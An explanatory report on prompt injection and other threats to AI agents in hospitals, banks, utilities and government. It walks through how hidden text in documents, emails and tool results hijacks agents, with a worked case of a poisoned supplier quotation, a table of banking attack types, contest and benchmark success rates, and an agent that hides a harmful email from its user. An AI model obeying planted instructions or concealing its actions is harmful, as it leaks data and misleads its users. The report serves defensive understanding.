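# Cybersecurity Threats to AI Agents in Critical Sectors, and the Privacy Risks They Bring

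## What AI agents are and how critical sectors use them

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, step by step, towards a goal. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in reply to the text it receives. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching a record, sending an email or changing a setting. A person decides what to do with a chatbot's answer, but an agent's output can start other programs without a person stepping in. That is most of the reason agents appeal to hospitals, banks, utilities and government offices, and it also creates most of the security problem, because anyone who takes control of an agent can use its tools. An agent also gathers personal data during ordinary work, and it can pass some of that data to the wrong person even without an attacker.

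### The agent loop

Agents work in a loop. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a paper about agents that run computing infrastructure, describes how an agent receives a goal, then repeatedly reasons over the text in front of it, picks a tool and looks at the result until it judges the goal met. For example, a nurse might type a request to book a discharged patient a follow-up visit within two weeks, with any blood tests done beforehand.

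1. The agent's software assembles the context window, meaning all the text the model reads before its next step. At this point the window holds the hospital's standing instructions, the nurse's request and a written description of each available tool.
2. The model writes a call to the record-search tool. It cannot open the record itself. Ordinary program code picks up the call, runs the search under the agent's own login and pastes the discharge summary into the context window.
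3. The model reads the longer window. The summary mentions warfarin, a blood thinner, and a clotting test due within seven days. So the next call goes to the laboratory's calendar.
4. The calendar returns its free slots. The model books one, then does the same with the clinic.
5. The model sends the patient a confirmation and writes a short report to the nurse. The report contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

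The discharge summary determined the agent's third step, which nobody had programmed. Podala Narasimha treats this as a security property of the loop, because whatever a tool returns goes back into the context window and can influence every later choice. The model also chooses its tools and their inputs while the task is running, so a reviewer cannot learn what the agent will do by reading its code. Because the nurse's request and the discharge summary reach the model as one stretch of text, an attacker who can get a sentence into the summary can try to give the agent orders, which is called prompt injection.

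Most working agents have a few more parts. Memory is text saved from earlier sessions, such as a note that this patient can only come in the mornings, which the software later puts back into the context window. Document retrieval searches an existing collection, such as the hospital's clinical guidelines, for passages related to the task and adds them to the window. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from security agencies in five countries, explains that some agents can also create sub-agents to handle parts of a job. The scheduling agent might give the laboratory booking to a sub-agent, get back only a two-line report, and act on that report without having seen the text it was based on.

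### Critical sectors, offices and machines

A sector is critical when its failure would endanger lives, the economy or national security. Health care, finance, energy, water and government appear on most countries' lists. The kind of computer system each sector runs on matters for agents. Information technology (IT) handles information such as patient records, email and payments. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, as in power plants and waterworks. A fault in IT can lose money, expose secrets or, through a wrong medical record, hurt someone. A fault in OT can change what equipment does, for example by opening a valve. Many organisations have both, including hospitals, which keep records on IT and use OT for ventilation and backup power.

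Engineers often sort these computers with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the physical process at level 0 up to the company's business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses the model to show where AI fits. The table follows that publication, which includes both established and potential uses.

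| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Readings that serve as training data, mainly for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | Lightweight predictive models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Predictive models that warn of equipment trouble |
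| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management software and archives of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and corporate systems | Language models and agents for workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive models, which turn sensor readings into a number or a warning, dominate levels 0 to 3. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. In this scheme, an agent runs on office systems, several levels away from any valve.

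That distance offers some protection, but it may shrink. CISA reports that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and it expects later devices to use AI for engineering and modifying control. An office agent can also affect a plant it isn't connected to. For example, if it drafts the maintenance schedule that the crew follows, it influences which pump gets serviced.

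### What an agent adds to the attack surface

An attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out. An ordinary hospital records program already has many such points, and the questionnaire for the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital IT (2026) covers many of them. Data enters when patients send messages, upload readings such as blood glucose or import records from other organisations, and when monitoring devices, telehealth services and scheduling apps write to the record. Data leaves when patients download their records or forward them to third parties, when apps read the records through programming interfaces, and when hospitals transmit data to information exchanges and public health agencies. Staff accounts, which the questionnaire does not list, can be used both to enter data and to retrieve it.

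An attacker generally needs a stolen password, excessive permissions or a flaw in the code to misuse one of these routes. If a patient sends a message asking the program to forward the chart to an outside address, the program only stores the message and shows it to whoever opens the inbox.

Now add an agent that reads the record and can act on it. All the old routes remain, and some new entry points appear:

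- the box where staff or patients type requests to the agent
- tool descriptions and tool results, including those from outside suppliers
- web pages and retrieved documents
- the agent's memory
- reports from sub-agents and other agents.

There are new exits as well:

- any tool that sends something out, including a plain web request, since a web address can carry data inside it
- the company that hosts the model, if the hospital does not run its own, because the context window goes there at each step
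- the agent's logs and memory, where copies of record text pile up outside the records program.

The Australian Signals Directorate says that each component of an agent widens the attack surface. Arguably the bigger change is that text can now trigger actions. The patient's message about forwarding the chart used to have no effect by itself, but it might work once an agent reads the inbox and has a tool that can send files. An attacker who once needed a software flaw may now need only to send the right message, and a hospital cannot close its message channels because patients and other hospitals depend on them.

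Security engineers classify possible damage by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only the right people can read the data. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the data or the actions based on it, and availability means that the system works when people need it. The scheduling agent could breach confidentiality by sending the discharge summary to a stranger, integrity by cancelling the clotting test, and availability by filling the laboratory's calendar with bookings for patients who do not exist. CISA distinguishes these security properties from safety, which it uses only for physical safety, such as keeping a dam or a treatment works from harming people. A loss of integrity can still lead to physical harm, as the cancelled clotting test could.

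Potential attackers differ mainly in their goals and in how much access they start with. Criminals want money, which they can get by diverting payments, selling records or holding a system to ransom. States want intelligence, and sometimes a foothold for later sabotage. CISA notes that network diagrams, asset inventories and similar engineering files stay valuable to an adversary for a long time. A utility's office agent that can read such files is therefore worth attacking even if it can't reach any machine. Insiders start with a legitimate account. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical employee outside the privileged IT group who asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both tasks and carries them out.

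Ordinary users can also pose a threat. A bank customer or a patient with no technical skill may still be able to type requests to an agent that has far more access than they do. Podala Narasimha's threat model includes low-privilege users who try this. It also includes a case with no adversary, where the model makes a mistake. Limiting what the agent can do helps in both cases.

### How many organisations use agents

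Finance has the best data on agent use. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

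The 80% figure covers agents with very different amounts of power. The same share, 80%, used agents to support decisions, but only 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for some actions, and 2% had agents that start and finish actions with little human involvement at the time. Firms could evidently report several kinds. The 46% figure is a better guide to how many firms are exposed to hijacked agents moving money, but it is probably still too high. At most 9% of firms foresaw letting agents make payments, place trades or sign off decisions about customers, even counting plans for the coming year.

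Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Results can vary widely depending on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* gives two earlier figures for the use of AI of any kind: 21% of finance and real estate firms in a general business survey, and around 75% in the regulators' own survey. The general survey included property firms and, it seems, many more small companies.

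Survey results elsewhere vary just as widely. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% used agents in their business, 25% were running pilots, and 90% had connected some sort of AI tool to internal systems, according to HK01's Chinese-language news report *代理型AI席捲金融業*. *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc* (Zhou, 2026) reports that a research institute in the same city surveyed firms between January and July and found that 13% had implemented agents and 56% planned to. *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) says that 52% of financial firms worldwide were already "experimenting" with agents, which is a looser standard than implementing them. Much of the gap between 13% and 80% probably comes from which firms answered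 and what they counted as an agent, so each figure is a weak estimate for finance as a whole.

Health care has good data on AI use but almost none on agents. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in the American Hospital Association's 2025 survey, weighted to represent the country. It found that 81% used AI and 77% used generative AI, which produces text or images. The most common use, at 73%, was software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note.

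Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 rate, but this slightly overstates the growth. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives the 2024 figure as 31.5%, which covers only generative AI built into the records system. The matching figure for 2025 is 61%, still nearly double the 2024 rate. Most US hospitals therefore already have a language model working inside the program that holds their patients' records.

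Nobody has measured nationally how many of them let a model act there. The association did not ask about agents in 2025. Its 2026 questionnaire adds a row for "agentic AI" that completes tasks autonomously, with a scheduling agent as the example, but no results have appeared. The analysis of the 2025 answers took until October 2026, so the first national figure may well not arrive before late 2027.

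No reliable figure exists for how widely the energy and water sectors use AI agents. CISA lists uses of AI in industrial plants but doesn't count them. The Australian Signals Directorate writes that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, but it also gives no figure.

Government also lacks a reliable figure for the share of public bodies that run agents, but there are individual projects. For example, the FCA is building an agent to help it supervise around 9,000 small firms that report market transactions, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

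## How instructions hidden in data take control of an agent

Prompt injection is an attack that uses text to give a model an attacker's instructions. A Twitter user coined the term in May 2022, but it spread that September, when the software developer Simon Willison proposed it independently in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Willison was responding to examples by Riley Goodside, who had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to translate English text into French. The text included an instruction to print a taunt instead of translating, and the model printed the taunt even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain tricks.

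Goodside's examples were direct injection, where the attacker types the hostile text into the application. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres et al., 2023) introduced indirect injection, where the attacker leaves the text in data that the application will read later. The researchers tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in a web page's code. When the page was open, the assistant coaxed the user into giving a real name, then offered a link that would send the name to the attacker. The researchers' attack on the coding assistant GitHub Copilot was less reliable and lost much of its effect inside larger programs.

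Indirect prompt injection is usually a bigger concern for agents than the direct kind, since the user is innocent and still wants the task done. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that an agent that refuses everything may stop the attack but also leaves the user's task undone.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which someone gets a model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. An injected instruction, by contrast, may be for a task that an office agent normally does, such as sending an email, and be harmful because of who gave it. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, list jailbreaking and indirect injection as separate threats but attribute both mainly to the failure to keep instructions apart from data. An attacker can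 also combine them. Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed a jailbreak but complied when the jailbreak arrived through a web page.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell orders from information

A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The agent's software inserts markers that label each part of the sequence as the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier output or a tool result. Developers train the model to give the operator's instructions the most weight and to treat tool results as information only. But the model learns this only from examples, and nothing in it blocks text labeled as a tool result from influencing the agent's next action. Such a block would make the agent useless, because it needs tool results to decide what to do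 next.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how weak the role labels are. They put each role's label around identical passages of web text and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then relabelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool results. In the four models tested, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76–88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The models represented text that sounded like a user as coming from the user, even though it was labelled as a tool result.

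A sentence merely claiming that the next words came from the user had a similar effect. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, the success rate rose from 2% for the commands that registered as least user-like to 70% for the most user-like. The models had roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may not behave the same way.

An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it, although position has nothing to do with authority. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models instructions that contradicted one another, such as different capitalisation styles for the same field name, and varied only how each instruction arrived. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72–95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, the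 models often followed the later one. When an operator's policy at the start of the context window conflicted with later text, the Qwen models usually followed the later text, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they acted. The models flagged the conflict or hedged in at most 2.9% of replies.

These were harmless conflicts, not attacks. Still, a tool result nearly always arrives after the operator's policy, so the operator cannot count on a rule at the start of the context window to override a conflicting instruction in that result.

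### One poisoned quotation

Suppose a water company uses an agent to help with purchasing. The agent can read documents that suppliers upload, search the company's records, send email and draft orders. A buyer asks it to compare three quotations for replacement pump seals and draft an order for the best one.

A week earlier, one of the suppliers, or someone who had broken into that supplier's email, added a paragraph to the last page of the supplier's quotation in white type on a white background. In it, the attacker poses as the water company's own purchasing office and asks whoever is handling the quotations to send the rival bids to an outside address for a price check. The attacker has not broken into anything at the water company and does not need to know when the agent will run.

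The agent opens the poisoned quotation last. Its document tool extracts the words and discards the colour and layout, so the hidden paragraph enters the context window looking just like the price table above it. Before this, the agent only had to compare the prices and draft the order. Now the context window also contains what sounds like a colleague's request, and when the model predicts the next step, it adds emailing the bids to the plan.

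The agent calls the email tool with the rival quotations attached. The call passes every permission check because the agent is allowed to send email. It is now a hijacked agent, using its own legitimate access to carry out an attacker's instructions.

The agent then returns to its original task, comparing the prices, drafting the order and telling the buyer which supplier is cheapest. Everything in that reply may be true, but the buyer would learn about the extra email only by checking the agent's log or sent mail.

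*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a reply like this from a public attack competition with 41 scenarios. The agent carried out the harmful action while giving the user a harmless email summary. The competitors knew more about the agent's conversation and tools than an outsider normally would. A real supplier would have to guess these details, and many attempts fail.

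### What can carry the text

An attacker can hide instructions in anything that outsiders can write to and the agent has a reason to read. Email is the simplest route, since anyone who knows the agent's address can send it text. A web page works only if the agent visits it, though Greshake and colleagues note that ordinary search-ranking tricks can bring the page to the top of the results. Documents such as invoices, contracts and manuals also arrive from outside all day. A model that accepts images can read words inside a picture, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) adds audio and messages from other agents to the list.

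Tool results are easier to overlook because they seem internal. But a database record may contain whatever a customer typed into a form, and a login log may store the name a stranger entered in a failed attempt. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that run computer networks and read tickets, logs and runbooks (written operating procedures). It checks whether an agent will change the network when the only authorisation for the change appears in one of those texts.

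Attackers often conceal the instructions they plant. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 27 used some form of concealment, such as burying the text in a long document, encoding it or placing it in an image. Attackers can also plant a short instruction that tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. They don't always need to conceal the text, though, because people often don't read the whole document. Few buyers, for example, read as far as page 40 of a supplier's terms.

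### Why the cure for SQL injection is not available

Security engineers had already met a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into an SQL command. A visitor can type the punctuation that closes the name field, followed by a new command. The programmer meant the visitor's text to be data, but the database also runs the new command in it, which may copy or delete the whole customer table.

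The solution is a parameterised query. The programmer sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a name to look up, even if it contains a valid command. This works because a database handles commands and values differently, and the programmer can specify which is which.

In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar solution, with one input for instructions and another for data. An OpenAI model already accepted the two separately but was still vulnerable. Four days after naming the problem, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no reliable way to beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had updated his original post to say that the two-input solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design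 of language models.

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the defence against SQL injection depends on a distinction between instructions and data that language models lack. A database engine executes instructions, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A model only predicts the next token, so a passage that a developer labels "data" still feeds into the same prediction as everything else. Filters, special training and clearer markers are attempts to add this distinction to models. They can make attacks harder, but David C sees a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

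David C would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a trusted program tricked into using its access for someone who lacks it. The purchasing agent fits this description because it could open the rival bids and the supplier could not. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that an attacker may get to use any tool the model can call, and should limit the damage in advance. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may not suit the job.

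The history of SQL injection partly explains the urgency. The attacks appeared in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when SQL was already a core part of many websites. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and David C fears a similar wave as organisations build language models into most of their software.

The argument applies to models as companies build them today. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that markers and warnings do not create a hard security boundary. It lists possible replacements, including blocks of text that the model could read but never obey, but treats them as research directions rather than working products.

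### Planted text that fits the task

Even a perfect barrier between instructions and data wouldn't stop every attack, because planted text can mislead an agent without giving it instructions. Suppose the buyer asks the agent to order the seals at the price in the water company's existing contract. The supplier's quotation, which the agent needs for the part numbers, contains a visible but false note that the contract price excludes a coating charge of £40 per seal. The agent adds the charge, and the company pays too much even though the agent used the right tool and supplier.

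Wang and colleagues found that the benchmarks they reviewed mostly left out such cases. In those tests the user's request settled every step in advance, so a defence could score well by making the agent disregard whatever it read. Real tasks often depend on what the agent finds, so the review introduces AgentPI, a benchmark of 200 cases. It covers five kinds of attack in four settings (banking, travel, office work and workplace chat), with ten cases for each attack in each setting. The table gives the review's banking examples.

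| Attack | What the user asks for | What the planted text does |
|---|---|---|
| Action switching | Check that a refund has arrived and move the same amount to savings | Orders the agent to pay a bill instead |
| Parameter manipulation | Transfer half the cost of a team dinner to a colleague | Adds a false correction to the dinner's total |
| Branch divergence | Transfer money only if the balance exceeds $5,000 | Claims that the balance is high enough, though the record shows $100 |
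| Reasoning corruption | Find the client who made the largest payment and send a rebate | Declares the records corrupt and names a different client |
| Delegation exploitation | Read a code from a payment record and use it to cancel the payment | Imitates a system error and proposes a transfer |

The first attack is an older kind, a command that hardly fits the user's task. The middle three fit it because they leave the user's goal unchanged and falsify something the agent needs to reach it. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences. Those that check each tool call could bring action switching and delegation exploitation close to zero, but they did little against the other three attacks. For example, a transfer to a colleague is an allowed action, and the check does not establish whether the amount is right.

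Wang and colleagues ran these tests on only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents. But Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, found a similar weakness in five newer models. Attacks that fit the task still succeeded 15.4% of the time under a defence that restricts tool calls, down from 17.0% without it.

If attacks need not look like instructions, they cannot be defined by their wording. Zhang and colleagues instead propose that planted text is an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. The note about the coating charge qualifies, because the buyer said that the contract sets the price. A false delivery date in the same quotation would not qualify, because the supplier is the proper source for its delivery dates. Zhang and colleagues would call that misinformation,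 and the agent would ordinarily need independent evidence to detect it.

The hardest cases are claims of permission. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The claim of approval is not an instruction, and it may be true. To test whether existing filters could detect such claims, they built 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority that the user might never have granted. Two widely available injection detectors did about as well as chance at telling the versions apart.

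Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can get all these cases right. An agent could have exactly the same information in two situations, even though the department head approved the refund in only one of them. Under a fixed policy, it must behave the same way in both. If it tends to pay, it will pay some fraudulent claims, and if it tends to refuse, it will block some genuine ones.

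This is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it applies only when the agent cannot check the claim. The agent could often check by verifying a digital signature, asking the user or looking in the approvals system. The water company could stop the coating-charge note from working by having its order tool accept prices only from the contract record. But it has no comparable record for much of what suppliers tell a buyer, such as whether the usual seal is out of stock and which substitute will fit.

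## How often attacks succeed, and what training and filters prevent

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The figure depends heavily on what the tester counts, so the same results can produce several correct figures. For example, attackers in a public contest in spring 2025 made 1.8 million attempts on AI agents and succeeded about 62,000 times, which is 3.4% of attempts. The organisers report 12.7% because they divided by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. They also report 100% because every model eventually failed at every type of task.

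### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails can usually try again, since sending another email or doctoring another document takes almost no effort. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 10 attempts, 63% over 100 and more than 99% over 500. So even when the success rate in a single test looks negligible, an attacker who keeps trying can still have a good chance of getting in, and will probably do so given enough attempts.

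Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often attacks succeed. It overestimated the risk for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack worked 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and over 99%.

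The likely reason is that some tasks are much harder to attack than others. If 2% of attempts succeed on half of an agent's tasks and none succeed on the other half, the average is still 1% per attempt. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts on a random task has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because half the tasks are impossible to attack. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports differences this large in tests of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. Each of 21 scenarios had 50 automated contests, and the attacker won more than 70% of them in seven scenarios and none in three.

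An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so later attempts may succeed more often than early ones. An organisation can counter this by blocking a sender after a few suspicious messages, but only if it notices them.

A criminal may also spread the attempts across many victims. If 100 hospitals that use the same model receive the same text, the results will tend to be correlated, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is lower than the formula suggests. But text that works at one hospital will probably work at many others.

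### Two public contests

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's agreement to find weaknesses. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the 2025 red-teaming contest in March and April with sponsorship from the UK government's AI Security Institute and several AI developers. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe how they built agents on 22 language models from eight developers and placed them in 44 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had mock tools, a policy for the agent to obey and a forbidden outcome. In one, the attacker had to get an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 without knowing which model they were attacking. An automated judge scored the entries, and human experts could review disputed ones.

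Indirect injection worked in 27.1% of sessions, while typing the attack into the chat worked in 5.7%. The gap was wider when the goal was a forbidden action, at 36.8% against 4.2%. These rates suggest that a hospital should worry more about attacks hidden in the emails its agent reads than about attacks typed into the chat. The overall rate of 12.7% is harder to apply to agents because the contest also counted attacks that produced forbidden text, such as scam messages, which involves no tool.

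Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models broke their policies in 20–60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. An attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks therefore needs far fewer tries than the contestants did.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports on Gray Swan's next contest, the one with 41 scenarios mentioned in the previous section. The contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

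Those rates understate how often the agents did harm. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of these also met the conditions for the reply. The most resistant models carried out the action in 1–3% of attempts. These higher rates are more relevant to a bank, which loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the payment.

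Contestants had inside knowledge, including the exact action they had to trigger, which probably inflated the rates. But they had only one turn, so the contest doesn't show what an attacker could do over a longer exchange.

Successful attacks increased roughly linearly with attempts, even against the most resistant models. Against several models, they increased faster between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants were reusing methods that had worked. By the end, contestants had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

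The organisers also took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. So a resistant model protects against attacks developed on weaker ones, but anyone who finds a way past the strongest model can probably use it against almost any other.

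The fall from 12.7% to a few percent does not measure a year's progress, because the later contest calculated the success rate per attempt instead of per session, used different scenarios, and usually required the attack to stay hidden.

### AgentDojo

Contests are expensive, so researchers usually test their defences on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that anyone can run. Many of the figures below come from tests on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), which began with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how it works. The agent operates in a simulated office, bank, travel service or workplace chat. Each test pairs an ordinary request, such as summarising unread emails, with an attacker's goal, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attacker's text appears where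 an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email.

After the agent finishes, ordinary program code checks whether the email went out or the money moved, which is more reliable than asking another language model to judge. Researchers also measure utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, because an agent that refused every request would otherwise look perfectly secure.

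AgentDojo has two weaknesses as a test of defences. Its standard attacks are public and, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, relatively simple, so a defence can do well by learning to recognise them. Its tasks also seldom require the agent to follow instructions in the material it reads. *StepGuard* (2026) therefore also uses AgentDyn, a newer benchmark in which the agent has to plan as it goes and some third-party instructions are helpful, so a defence that ignores all of them would lose points.

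### Training and filters

Two common defences that don't change the agent's design are training the model to ignore injected instructions and screening text or actions with a filter.

To train a model to resist these attacks, developers collect examples in which a document or tool result contains a planted instruction. They then adjust the model until it ignores the instruction and continues with the user's task. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeed only 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way.

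How a developer trains a model seems to affect its resistance to attacks more than how capable the model is. In the later Gray Swan contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored almost the same on a graduate-level science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across all 13 models, the organisers found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between capability and resistance.

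Training may teach a model to ignore text it should act on. For example, the scheduling agent in the first section was right to book the clotting test by the deadline in the discharge summary. A model that had learned to disregard every instruction in a document might skip the test. The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed would mostly not detect this problem.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller trained model, that looks for signs of an attack. It can check a document before the agent reads it, or a tool call before the tool runs. A probe is a related kind of filter that looks for signs of injection in the model's internal activity. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has added a filter that screens a coding agent's actions before they run.

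Filters can greatly reduce how often attacks succeed. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, summarises tests that Anthropic published in April 2026 on agents that use a web browser, with and without Anthropic's added safeguards. The percentages are shares of 148 test cases.

| Model | Attack success without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.41% | 4.05% |
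| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.68% | 0% |

The safeguards stopped more than nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against the two older models. Only one attack succeeded against Mythos Preview without the safeguards, so they could make little difference there.

Safeguards made much less difference to Opus 4.6 in a different test, where the agent operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A filter that stops most single attacks may be much less effective against an attacker who keeps trying.

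Filters also block some legitimate work. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and an agent reads 20 documents for each task. If the errors are independent, the filter will interrupt about 18% of harmless tasks, by the same formula used for repeated attempts. Where attacks are rare, most alarms will also be false. If one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and the filter catches it, staff will still see about 100 false alarms for each real one and may well start dismissing every alarm.

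Filters can also take time and money. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that checking an agent's actions could make it up to three times as expensive to run. Some defences blocked attacks by refusing early, which made the agent useless for complex tasks. Defences that check only the text were cheaper but did little against more sophisticated attacks. None of the eight protected the agent reliably while keeping it useful and fast.

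### Attackers who adapt

Most published attack success rates for defences come from fixed attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

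Training protected poorly against the adapted attacks, whose success rate against Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%. The success rate also rose, from as low as 1% to above 95%, against two defences that add wording to the prompt to remind the model which text to trust. Three of four filters let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several filters did not solve the problem either. The filters could have caught more attacks only by flagging many more harmless documents, because much of the hostile text looked like ordinary office correspondence.

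Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. Automated testing is therefore only a minimum test of a defence.

These results don't mean that 90% of attacks on a protected hospital would succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters also received each filter's score as feedback, which a criminal emailing a hospital wouldn't get. But only one of the four filters was proprietary, so a patient attacker could probably practise on a private copy of one of the others. The study also mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas a careful organisation would combine several kinds.

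Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. They are more doubtful about training on a fixed list of attacks. In earlier research on image recognition, training produced real resistance only when developers generated new attacks during training, and only against the kind of attack they had used.

### Results for current models

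The largest developers have mostly accepted that training and filters cannot guarantee safety. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Penligent, a security company, reports that OpenAI's March 2026 guidance advises designers to limit the harm a successful attack can do instead of relying on detecting every attack. Architectural defences do this by restricting what an agent can do even after someone hijacks it.

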